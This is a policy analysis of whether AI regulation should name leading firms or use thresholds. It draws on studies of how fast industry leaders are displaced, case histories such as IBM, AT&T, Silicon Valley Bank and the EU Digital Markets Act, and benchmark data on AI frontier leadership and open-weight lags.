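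Under these models, leading firms should keep their lead when progress improves the existing product, and are more likely to lose it when a new method makes that product worthless. In AI, ever larger training runs of a familiar kind would favour the current leaders, while a cheap and radically different way of building AI systems would favour outsiders. This is at most a tendency, since a leader can also introduce a new method, as OpenAI did with o1.

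*Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma* (Igami, 2013) models competition between hard disk drive makers from 1981 to 1998 and estimates how much each of these motives contributed to established companies' slowness in moving to new kinds of drive. Those companies had strong reasons to move before the entrants, as Gilbert and Newbery would expect, and substantially lower costs, but they still moved later. Their reluctance to take sales from their own older drives explained at least 51% of the gap in timing.

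Clayton Christensen, a business scholar, blamed the displacement of leading disk drive makers on their attention to their best customers. In *Rigid Disk Drive Industry*, he argues that the leaders worked hard on the components those customers wanted and ignored new groups of buyers, whom entrants served with drives of a different design. The new drives improved quickly, and the entrants eventually drove out most of the large companies that had founded the industry. In *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997), he compares disk drives to fruit flies, which geneticists study because their generations are so short.

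An industry chosen for its turbulence is a poor guide to how often leading firms are displaced elsewhere. An analysis available from Foresight for Development tested Christensen's theory and found that entrants whose technology started out worse than the established one caused 8% of the cases in which a new technology displaced an old one, and 25% of the cases in which one company displaced another. Established companies were significantly more likely than entrants to be the disrupters. A successor that is already large will probably meet a revenue or spending test for firm-based obligations.

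### Entry, shake-out and imitation

Leaders also tend to be less secure early in an industry's life than later. Steven Klepper's 1996 explanation is that research into cheaper production methods pays best for the companies that sell the most, because the savings apply to every unit sold. Companies that enter early and grow can afford more of this research, which cuts their costs further. Prices fall until newcomers can no longer make a profit. Entry then stops and the smaller companies leave. The few large companies that remain after this shake-out are hard to dislodge.

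Kato's *Empirical Studies on the Dynamics of Industries* describes how the number of Japanese motorcycle makers grew and then dropped sharply in the first 20 years after the Second World War. The leaders' market shares were volatile at first and stabilized once the industry matured. Companies that had entered early and on a large scale were more likely to survive.

AI has some of the features that Klepper's account depends on. A training run costs the same however many people use the model, so a company with many customers pays less per customer. As runs get more expensive, fewer companies can pay for them, which should lead to a shake-out and more stable leadership. But Klepper's large companies gain their advantage from research that benefits mainly themselves. If a rival can copy a model cheaply, as distillation allows, the cost of the original run protects the leader much less.

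Sutton's cases suggest that easy imitation can help keep leading firms in place. Japanese margarine makers introduced new varieties rapidly, but their market shares hardly moved because rivals copied every success immediately. Beer makers copied each other's bottles and cans in the late 1970s, with equally little effect on market shares. In the 1980s Asahi, then the fourth-largest brewer, launched a dry beer. Its rivals were slow to respond, and Asahi rose to second place. Kirin, the leader, eventually launched its own dry beer, but it never sold as well as Asahi's.

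Quick copying can protect a leader's sales, because the leader can copy its challengers too. In the longer term, according to EIG's *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023), followers who can't learn from the leader fall further behind and become discouraged, while the leader eases off and fewer start-ups enter. ITIF's *No, Market Leaders Are Not Driving Declines in Innovation and Economic Dynamism* (2024) disputes both the theory and the mathematics behind this. In AI, the same few companies might go on making most of the sales, so that a regulator's list of them looked up to date, while their models' abilities appeared a few months later in the products of companies not on it.

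### How fast a list goes out of date

Tuck School of Business's *Don't Cry for Coca-Cola*, which summarises an earlier study by Golder, Irwin and Mitra, reports that more than 95% of leading brands kept their position from one year to the next, but half lost it over a couple of decades.

The same arithmetic applies to a list of companies in a law, a settlement or a set of voluntary commitments, if each leader has the same chance of keeping its place every year, one year's result doesn't affect the next, and a company that loses its place doesn't return. On average, 59% of the listed companies will still be leading after five years if the yearly chance is 0.9 (0.9^5), and 17% if it is 0.7 (0.7^5). Half will have been displaced after about six and a half years in the first case and just under two in the second.

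Studies of other industries suggest that in most cases a leading firm has a chance above 0.9 of keeping its lead each year. The table converts their findings into the same terms by assuming that this chance is the same every year, except for Sutton's five-year figure, which he observed directly.

| Study | Who counts as a leader | Yearly chance of staying | Still leading after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
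| Golder, Irwin and Mitra | Top consumer brand | 94 to 99% | 75 to 94% |
| Bessen and colleagues, recent years | One of the top four US companies in an industry | 97% | 88% |
| Sutton | Top Japanese company, against its nearest rival | 96% | 80% |
| Kato and Honjo | Top Japanese company | 95% | 77% |
| Bessen and colleagues, around 2000 | One of the top four US companies in an industry | 95% | 76% |
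| Golder and Tellis | First company to sell a new product, since 1945 | 87% | 50% |

Assuming a constant yearly chance of displacement is a simplification that does not fit Sutton's data. Nine of his 45 leaders had fallen behind within five years. At that rate, only about half would have stayed in front for fifteen years, but 34 (76%) did. Close contests were settled early, and the leaders that remained had bigger margins. A list drawn up when the leading firms are close together may therefore go out of date quickly at first and then more slowly.

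The assumption that firms lose their lead independently also matters. Suppose a regulator lists five leading firms, each with a 90% chance per year of staying in the lead. If the firms' chances are independent, there is only a 7% chance that all five still lead after five years, but the list will rarely be entirely wrong. If one new method would displace all five together, there is a 59% chance that the list is still fully correct and a 41% chance that it is entirely wrong. The expected number of firms still leading is the same in both cases, but in the second the regulator would get no gradual warning.

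A government that designates companies can update its list. If each listed company has a 90% chance of still being a leader a year later, updating the list every two years would keep at least 81% of the names correct on average. If that chance is 70%, average accuracy would fall to 70% before each revision even with annual updates. Voluntary commitments are harder to update, because a new leader has the least reason to sign them when it has just overtaken its rivals by moving faster.

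A criterion that names no companies doesn't go out of date the way a list of firms does, but it covers new leaders only if they meet it. Take a spending test, and suppose that each leader has a 0.7 chance of keeping its position each year, that the original leaders stay above the threshold, and that 90% of the companies replacing them are above it too. After five years the test would cover 92% of the leaders, compared with 17% for the original list. If only 20% of the successors were above the threshold, as might happen in an industry like disk drives, the test would cover about 33%.

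Evidence on who the successors are is therefore more useful for designing a firm trigger than the displacement rate. No newcomer took the lead in any of Sutton's industries, which suggests that successors are usually firms already in the industry. In *Changes In Concentration, Turbulence, And The Dynamics Of Market Shares*, Davies and Geroski (2000) studied over 200 leading British firms from 1979 to 1986 and found that concentration was usually fairly stable even when individual market shares moved a lot. In such an industry, a size test would cover roughly as many companies each year, though not always the same ones, which is some reassurance about workload.

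### Market share and dangerous models

The main problem with applying these studies to AI policy is that nearly all of them rank companies by sales. Moonshot would not have ranked near the top by market share when it released K3. A company can also keep selling the most after its models are no longer the best, because customers know its name or have built their systems around its products. In that case, market share would make leadership in AI look more stable than it is.

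*Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) measures technological displacement more directly. It compares how a company describes its technology in its annual report with the patents of other companies, and finds that companies with more overlap later lose profits, revenue and employees. This overlap measures the threat to a company's business, but regulators need to know who can build a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

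A new generation of products also does not necessarily bring a new danger. When smaller disk drives replaced larger ones, the leading companies changed but nobody was at greater risk. An AI model might likewise take over the market because it is cheaper or more pleasant to talk to, with no dangerous ability that its predecessors lacked. A company can still matter after it loses the lead. The 41% of companies that no longer belong on a five-year-old list of leaders may still have dangerous models, so if the list is used to identify companies with such models, its main fault is the companies it leaves out.

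A few years of AI history can't settle the yearly chance that a leading developer keeps its place. Suppose five developers had led for four years, giving 20 yearly observations, and a developer had lost its place in two of them. The estimated yearly chance of staying would be 0.9, but the standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.68 to 0.99. At those rates, anywhere from 15% to 94% of the names on a list of the leaders might still be right after five years. The true uncertainty is wider because the developers use similar methods and the same chips, so their fortunes aren't independent.

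## Case histories of firm-specific oversight after the market moved

Government oversight of particular companies tends to fail in three ways when the market changes. A government may keep supervising a company after its importance has faded, a size threshold may miss a smaller company that can do serious damage, or a newcomer may become important well before any regulator covers it. The five cases here include all three failures, along with some designations that regulators updated or removed in good time. Because the cases are famous ones, they show how such oversight fails but not how often.

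### IBM: a thirteen-year suit and a forty-five-year decree

On 17 January 1969, the US Justice Department sued IBM for monopolising general-purpose computers and asked the court to break it up. The suit concerned IBM's alleged conduct, such as giving away software and announcing machines that it knew it probably couldn't deliver on time, so it bound no other firm. Feder (1982), in *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position*, reported that the pretrial work took more than six years and the trial almost as long, at a cost to the government of up to $13.4 million. Levy and Weizer, in *System Error*, counted more than 104,000 pages of transcript and argued that the suit had raised computer prices. The government dropped the case on 8 January 1982.

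The industry had changed by then, though less in IBM's main business than outside it. Salmans (1982), in *Dominance Ended, I.B.M. Fights Back*, quoted a consultant's estimate that IBM's share of the mainframe market had fallen from 70% to 62% since the suit began. IBM had entered the small-computer market late and lost ground to companies such as Apple and Prime. Some newcomers' sales had grown fivefold in five years, while IBM's had less than doubled.

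According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Memorandum on the 1969 Case* (1995), William Baxter, the official responsible, dropped the lawsuit because he saw very little evidence that IBM had gained or kept its market share unlawfully. He said that IBM's share was still very substantial, depending on how one defined the market. His stated reason was the weak evidence, not a change in the market, so a faster case might have failed for the same reason.

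An older settlement lasted much longer. In 1952 the department accused IBM of monopolising tabulating machines, the punched-card equipment that offices used before computers. IBM settled in 1956 by accepting a consent decree, a court order to which the defendant agrees. The decree made IBM sell machines as well as lease them, and supply parts and manuals to customers who wanted repairs done elsewhere. It still mattered after IBM stopped making tabulating machines because it also covered computers. A duty attached to a company can continue to apply when the company changes products, but it doesn't bind a competitor that its customers switch to.

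IBM asked the court to end the decree in June 1994. In *United States v. International Business Machines Corp* (S.D.N.Y. 1997), Judge Griesa found that IBM's market power had greatly diminished and that competition had made the decree obsolete. The decree was also doing some harm. IBM had kept surplus spare-parts outlets open because closing them would have provoked complaints under the decree.

Even so, the last provisions ran until July 2001. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Memorandum in Support of Judgment Termination* explains that customers and independent repair companies had invested expecting the decree to protect them, and some mainframe users couldn't yet move their work to other machines. Those are good reasons for a phase-out, but they don't explain why the process started only in 1994. The New York Times' *I.B.M. and the Limits of a Consent Decree* (1994) described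 a proposal for regular reviews in which anyone who wanted to keep a decree would have to justify it.

### AT&T: release in stages

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, based its rules on a criterion rather than naming a firm. In 1980 it defined a "dominant" carrier as one with market power, judged by factors such as the size of competitors, barriers to entry, and control of facilities that rivals needed. *Analyzing Telecommunications Market Competition* (Jamison, Berg and Jiang, 2009) describes how the FCC kept AT&T under full regulation while relaxing its rules for newcomers, partly because AT&T owned about 80% of the country's local telephone lines.

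AT&T lost its local telephone lines when the government broke it up in 1984. Its share of long-distance revenue then fell from about 90% to 55.2% in 1994, and to just under half in 1997, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *FCC Releases Report on Long Distance Market* (1999). The commission kept AT&T classified as a dominant carrier until October 1995, eleven years after the break-up.

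The FCC had loosened the rules well before that. In 1989 it stopped regulating AT&T's profits and limited its prices instead. In 1991 it lifted the price limits on most business services, letting AT&T change those prices on fourteen days' notice without filing cost data. AT&T asked for full release in September 1993. The commissioners granted it 5–0 over the objections of AT&T's rivals MCI and Sprint, as The Virginian-Pilot's *FCC Frees AT&T from Rules Regarding Long-Distance Tolls* (1995) reported. State regulators made their own decisions. The California Public Utilities Commission (1997) had labelled AT&T dominant in 1984 and was still considering its request for release in August 1997.

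AT&T's falling market share does not settle whether the FCC waited too long to release it from regulation. Shepherd and Graniere (1990) held that AT&T was still dominant, with over 70% of the market and no close rival. They also held that regulation had sped up its decline by preventing it from matching competitors' prices. Shepherd expected the decline to slow or reverse as the FCC removed those restraints. Instead the share kept falling, which makes an earlier release look fairly safe in hindsight. But when only the leader has to follow a rule, its loss of market share is partly an effect of the rule. Burdensome AI safety duties that bind only today's leaders could likewise help a newcomer without such duties to overtake them.

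The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) handled the remaining concerns well. It had evidence that AT&T, MCI and Sprint were raising their basic rates in step, and it treated this as an industry-wide problem. AT&T had also promised to keep its rates uniform across the country, which mattered most to Alaska and Hawaii. Congress required uniform rates by law in 1996, and the FCC applied the requirement to every long-distance carrier and released AT&T from its promise. The FCC's *Petition for Rulemaking to Reclassify AT&T Corp. as Having Dominant Carrier Status* (1997) records that Hawaii wanted a further duty on AT&T alone. The commission refused, but it kept the special obligations on AT&T's Alaskan subsidiary for certain services in which the subsidiary was still dominant. Legislators could similarly turn one leading AI company's voluntary safety commitments into rules for all its competitors.

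### Systemic designation: a list that emptied

After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary. The council can place an insurer or other non-bank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress, or the nature, size or interconnectedness of its business, could threaten financial stability. Designating a company requires a two-thirds vote that includes the chair, and the council must review each designation every year. Dechert's *And Then There Was One* (2017) lists the four companies the council designated: AIG and GE Capital in July 2013, Prudential that September, and MetLife in December 2014. AIG's designation came nearly five years after the government's 2008 rescue had shown the danger.

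GE Capital is the clearest success. After its designation, the company sold more than $200 billion in lending assets and relied less on short-term borrowing. It asked for release on 31 March 2016, and the council agreed on 28 June without a dissenting vote, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Announces Rescission of Nonbank Financial Company Designation* (2016). The company got out of the rules by becoming less dangerous, and regulators should want to offer firms that way out.

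The other releases were more contentious. AIG had also shrunk, but three council members voted against releasing it in September 2017, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Another SIFI designation falls* (2017) reported. MetLife won its release in court. Prudential, the only firm still on the list, complained of an "unbalanced playing field" in a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Regulator Lifts Systemic Risk Tag on Slimmed-Down AIG* (2017). Its release in October 2018 left the list empty, as Regulation Tomorrow's *The last SIFI falls* (2018) noted.

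An empty list would be a good result if no remaining company posed a comparable risk. It is hard to tell whether that was so, because a company joins the list only if officials decide to investigate it and then win a two-thirds vote of the council. Dodd-Frank's rule for banks, by contrast, covered every bank with more than $50 billion in assets without a vote, about thirty banks by the American Action Forum's count.

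The council has also kept changing its approach, although the law's test has stayed the same. In 2019 it committed to addressing risky activities first and designating companies only if that failed, a version of the choice between activity-based and entity-based rules. It dropped that order of priority in 2023 and proposed guidance to restore it in March 2026 (Federal Register, 2026). The proposed guidance would also bring back a cost-benefit test and count only threats of severe damage to the broader economy. A company with the same risks could therefore face different odds of designation in 2022, 2024 and 2027. Discretion lets regulators cover a newcomer that nobody foresaw, but whether they do depends on the officials in charge.

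### Silicon Valley Bank: dangerous below the line

The automatic threshold for banks also had problems. In 2018 Congress raised it from $50 billion to $250 billion and let the Federal Reserve decide how strictly to treat banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. The Federal Reserve's 2019 rules put most of those banks in its lightest category for large banks, which had much looser requirements for holding cash and easily sold assets.

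Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology start-ups and their investors, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew about $42 billion, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. Regulators closed it on the morning of 10 March. They had considered the bank too small for their strictest rules, but after it failed the government declared a systemic risk so that it could protect every depositor in full.

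The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, led by Vice Chair Michael Barr and published in April 2023, estimated how the bank would have fared under the earlier rules, which would have required it to hold enough easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals. It would have fallen short by about 9% in December 2022 and 17% in February 2023. Supervisors would have had a clear warning three months before the run, though they might not have acted on it. When the bank failed, it already had 31 unresolved supervisory criticisms, about three times the number for similar banks. The review blamed the bank's managers and slow supervisors as well as the looser rules.

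Oversight was also slow to take effect. The bank moved into the Federal Reserve's programme for large banks in February 2021, but it didn't get its first ratings under that programme until August 2022, and it would not have faced an official stress test until 2024. Such transition periods may suit a bank that grows by a few per cent a year, but this one had tripled in size in two years.

Total assets also didn't reflect what made the bank fragile. About 94% of its deposits were above the federal insurance limit, so almost all its customers had reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. Many also belonged to the same circles of founders and investors and heard the same rumours. A much smaller bank with such customers might have collapsed as quickly, though it would probably have caused less alarm in Washington.

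### The Digital Markets Act: criteria with a review

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, in force since November 2022, tries to avoid several of these problems. It imposes duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose services connect businesses with consumers. Apple, for example, must allow other companies' app stores on its phones. The Act presumes a company to be a gatekeeper if it meets all of these tests:

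- annual turnover in the European Economic Area of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year
- a listed type of service, such as a search engine or an app store, that it offers in at least three EU countries
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users of that service in the EU, in each of the last three years

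A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate one that falls short of the numbers after an investigation.

In September 2023 the Commission designated Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, for 22 services in total. It added Apple's iPad operating system in April 2024, although it had slightly too few monthly users to meet the numerical threshold, and Booking.com in May 2024. It removed Facebook Marketplace in April 2025 because the service had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024. That left seven companies and 23 services. In November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, which also fell short of the numerical thresholds.

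ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, argued in court that it shouldn't count as a gatekeeper because it was a challenger to the established companies. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in July 2024. The law's criterion for gatekeepers covered ByteDance without any amendment, whereas a list of the leading social networks made in 2017 would have left it out.

The EU's Digital Markets Act uses a three-year test to show that a company's position is lasting, which delays the Act's duties. A service that first passes the user thresholds in 2024 meets the test at the end of 2026. Its owner then has two months to notify the European Commission, which has 45 working days to decide. The duties apply six months later, in about November 2027, almost four years after the service became that large. The Commission can move sooner by investigating, and it can impose some of the duties on a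 company it expects to become entrenched. Without such an investigation, developers would have released several generations of AI models before the Act bound a newcomer. As enacted, the Act's list of services also has no entry for AI models, though some AI products might count as search engines or virtual assistants.

### What carries over to AI

These regulators made some decisions quickly and others very slowly, as the interval between each formal step and its result shows.

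| Step | Start | Result | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's release from its decree | IBM's request, June 1994 | Last provisions end, July 2001 | 7 years |
| AT&T's release | AT&T's request, September 1993 | Order, October 1995 | 25 months |
| Silicon Valley Bank's first ratings as a large bank | Transfer, February 2021 | Ratings, August 2022 | 18 months |
| Facebook Marketplace's release | Meta's request, March 2024 | Decision, April 2025 | 13 months |
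| Booking.com's designation | Notification, March 2024 | Duties apply, November 2024 | 8 months |
| GE Capital's release | GE's request, March 2016 | Vote, June 2016 | 3 months |

Bringing Booking.com under the EU's Digital Markets Act took eight months, even though the company had notified the Commission itself and the criteria were already in law. The British AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail the frontier by four to seven months. If an AI regulator took eight months too, companies with open models could match a newcomer's abilities before the newcomer's duties began. A rule that applied as soon as a developer crossed a threshold, without an official decision, would remove part of the delay.

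Regulators have to decide in which markets or capabilities a company leads. IBM kept most of the mainframe business while others took the lead in small computers. The FCC treated the United States as a single market, so AT&T could lose its dominant status nationally while its Alaskan subsidiary kept a monopoly in remote villages. A similar question arises with Moonshot's K3, which was near the top in coding but well behind in hacking.

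The comparison with AI is weakest on size. Market power depends on having customers, so when AT&T lost half the market, much of the reason for regulating it went too. GE Capital became safer by selling its assets. An AI developer that loses its customers still has its models, which can do as much damage as before if they are stolen. Continuing to supervise a company after it has lost its importance is therefore less of a mistake in AI than it was with IBM, at least for duties to guard existing models.

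Missing a small AI laboratory is worse than missing a small bank. Silicon Valley Bank was below the line for the strictest rules, but it was still one of the twenty largest banks in the United States, and a bank a hundredth of its size could not have caused the same alarm. A laboratory's size does not limit the harm its model might do in the same way. A laboratory also does not need customers in a country to affect that country. ByteDance came under European law because tens of millions of Europeans used TikTok, but a laboratory in Beijing can publish its model's weights without selling anything in Europe or America, and a threshold based on users or sales there would never reach it.

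## Measurements of who leads in AI and how fast others follow

The European Commission needed eight months to bring Booking.com under its rules. An AI regulator that slow has a problem only if newcomers or followers reach the front in less than eight months. Research groups now publish figures on which developer has the best model, which others are close, and how long open-weight models take to match it.

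### How researchers compare models

No single test captures what a model can do, so researchers combine many. Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges results from a large set of benchmarks (standard collections of questions or tasks). It infers how hard each benchmark is by comparing the results of models that took several, and gives more weight to a good result on a hard one. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. The best models therefore gained about 1.5 points a month in that period. A model built for one speciality may score low on the index even if it is very good at that speciality.

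Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, changes the tests in its Intelligence Index from time to time. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June 2026 (yaroslavvb 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*), and its successor, Fable 5.1, scored 53 in October (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). The tests had presumably become harder, since Anthropic is unlikely to have made its model worse. Artificial Analysis keeps a separate Progress Index on a common scale for comparisons over time.

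Other rankings use people's preferences. A visitor to an "arena" website types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into chess-style ratings, in which a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of contests. Voters reward style as well as ability, and they can't tell whether a model could break into a network. Rankings often differ. Interconnects reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came first in an arena for website code, second on one composite index and third on the Intelligence Index.

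Benchmark rankings can also differ from how useful models are in everyday work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that K3 might score above Claude Fable 5 on their composite of four benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and partly to developers training on tasks that closely resemble public tests.

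Researchers usually express the distance between two models as a lag in months, because few people know what an eight-point gap on an index means. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between a closed model, one available only through its developer's own service, first reaching a score on the Progress Index and a developer publishing the weights of a model with that score. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag then grew by a day each day, reaching 93 days by 3 December, although neither model had changed.

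### Who has held first place

OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and Epoch AI found that no model since has led for a third as long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports 17 changes of leader since February 2024, with a median time in the lead of about seven weeks.

Those figures count models, and in several cases the new leader came from the same company as the old one. For rules about firms, changes of developer matter more. The table shows these changes, calculated from the dated scores that Epoch AI published up to 28 May 2026, with 2024 filled in from an October 2025 Epoch AI release. Some models from 2023 and 2024 have no score, so the early dates are approximate.

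| In front from | Developer | Model that took the lead | Days in front |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI | GPT-4 | 352 |
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 74 |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | 38 |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview and o1-mini | 194 |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | 84 |
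| July 2025 | xAI | Grok 4 | 29 |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | 103 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 23 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 70 |
| February 2026 | Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.4 Pro | 84, to 28 May |

The lead passed between companies twelve times, but only four companies held it. OpenAI led for 925 of the 1,171 days, Anthropic for 158, Google for 59 and xAI for 29. OpenAI was in the lead at the end of every May from 2023 to 2026, so a yearly check on that date would have shown no change of leader. Much of the market data on older industries is also collected once a year and could hide similar changes.

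A fixed list of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, chosen with hindsight, would have included the leading developer on 98% of those days. A rule binding whichever company was in first place would have had to switch companies twelve times, and in four of those cases the new leader lost first place within a month.

First place is also often too close to call. In the scores Epoch AI published in October 2025, Google's June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 146.1, Grok 4 scored 145.8 and o3 scored 144.2, so Google led for much of that summer and xAI never did. By May 2026, Epoch AI had re-estimated the scores at 147.4 for Grok 4, 147.3 for o3 and 146.7 for Gemini. The uncertainty range for Grok 4 alone ran from 144 to 154. A duty tied to first place would have fallen on Google or xAI depending on which set of scores was used.

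The lead kept moving among the same companies after May. In July, Interconnects ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol second. By late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the Capabilities Index, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief*. At about the same time, Artificial Analysis placed Astra five points behind Opus 5.5. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the Capabilities Index, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

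### The United States and China

All four companies in the table are American. Epoch AI found that American developers had made every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Epoch AI measured the gap on each day as the time since the leading American model was last no better than that day's best Chinese model, treating scores within one point as equal. The fourteen-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

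When that series ended in December 2025, no Chinese model had passed o3, which OpenAI had released that April. On the May 2026 scores, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in January 2026, and its K2.6 passed GPT-5 in April. In July, Interconnects judged that K3 had cut the American lead to perhaps three to five months, from a disputed six to nine.

Moonshot's K3.1 Pro came closer still when it went on sale on 23 October, 52 days after Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same score on the Progress Index. Moonshot released the weights twelve days later. The 52-day gap is less than half the smallest in Epoch AI's series, but it comes from a different index and is measured on the day most favourable to Moonshot, so the average gap in late 2026 was longer. American models still held first place on both indexes that autumn.

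Chinese developers did this with much less hardware. Bogaart and colleagues reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Interconnects suggests that the gap in computing power used for training is smaller because Chinese laboratories have had fewer customers to serve, so they can use more of their chips that way, and because some obtain chips despite American export controls.

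### Newcomers and companies that fell back

xAI, founded in 2023, reached the front by spending heavily. Epoch AI's rough estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 operations, nearly eight times its rough estimate for GPT-5. Any plausible compute or spending trigger would have caught a company that trained on that scale.

Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 operations, about an eighty-sixth of the figure for Grok 4. K2.5 came out six and a half months later and scored slightly higher, 148.2 against 147.4. The Grok figure is speculative, and the comparison overstates Moonshot's efficiency because training methods had improved in the meantime and the count leaves out any computing that other companies spent on models from which Moonshot may have learned. Even if the true ratio were ten, K2.5 would be below 10^26 operations, and its estimated total is also below the EU's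 10^25 threshold.

Moonshot then built a larger model, K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, up from about one trillion in the K2 series. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the next model as K3 with far more computing spent on post-training, which refines a model after pre-training. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, which reinforces a model's successful attempts at tasks, across hundreds of fields. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On the day of release, Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 55 points, behind only Opus 5.5 with 58. Willison noted that K3.1 Pro cost half as much to use as Opus 5.5.

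| Developer | Model | How near it came | What is known of its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | 130 days behind | 4 × 10^24 operations |
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | First for about four weeks, on later scores | 5 × 10^26 operations, a rough estimate |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max, April 2026 | 9 points below the leader on the Capabilities Index | 1.5 × 10^25 operations for an earlier model, Qwen3-Max, a rough estimate |
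| Moonshot | K3, July 2026 | 95 days behind | 2.8 trillion parameters |
| Moonshot | K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 64 days behind | K3's training plus much more post-training |
| Amazon | Ergo, December 2026 | 175 days behind | Not published |

(The lags in days are Raschka's, measured on the day the weights came out.)

Other companies have entered without getting as close to the front. Money and computing evidently don't guarantee a place there. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* reports that Arcee AI, an American start-up, began releasing an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters in January 2026. Thinking Machines, a well-funded American laboratory, released its first model, Inkling, in mid-2026. Interconnects called Inkling strong, but not in the same class as K3. The French company Mistral used about as much computing on Mistral Large 2 in 2024 as OpenAI had used on GPT-4, but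 in May 2025 Mistral's Medium 3 was still 12 points behind o3.

Large companies have also dropped back, although some returned. Google held first place for two weeks in early 2026, but in July Interconnects ranked it seventh, behind companies including Moonshot, Z.ai and Meta. In October its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 on the Capabilities Index, tying Claude Fable 5.1 and bringing Google closer to the front than it had been since February. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in July 2024, but nine months later its Llama 4 Maverick was more than ten points below Gemini 2.5 Pro. In April 2026 Meta's Muse Spark was within three points of the leader, and by July Meta was sixth on the Interconnects list. Baichuan and 01.AI, two of the Chinese laboratories with models on the index in 2023, weren't on that list.

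A spending test would have covered Google and Meta throughout, which seems right for companies that can return to the front within months. A trigger based on closeness to the best model might have stopped covering Google in July and covered it again in October. Moonshot is a harder case for a spending test because, according to Interconnects, Chinese laboratories have raised orders of magnitude less capital than American ones, and catching up costs less than inventing the next method.

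### How far open-weight models trail

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had lagged the best models of any kind by an average of three months since January 2023. In May 2026 it put the average for that year at four months, or eight points on the Capabilities Index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 1.5 points a month, eight points would take a little over five months, so the four-month estimate looks reasonable if slightly low.

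The lag on hacking seems to be longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, used 70 short tasks, from ones a technically minded novice could solve to ones that need an expert. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI has less confidence in the results from the longer attacks because it has fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so their true ability may be a little higher.

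In October, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, matched the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Lyptus Research, whose work The Decoder summarised, used 291 hacking tasks and put the lag at 5.7 months. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, five months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but their figure is close to the others.

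Cloutier and colleagues divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era. OpenAI's o1-preview began the era of reasoning models in September 2024, and an updated DeepSeek R1 caught up after 8.5 months. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 began the era of autonomous agents in November 2025, and Kimi K2.6 overtook it after 4.8 months. Open models took six months to match OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was stronger than Opus 4.5 on the same tests.

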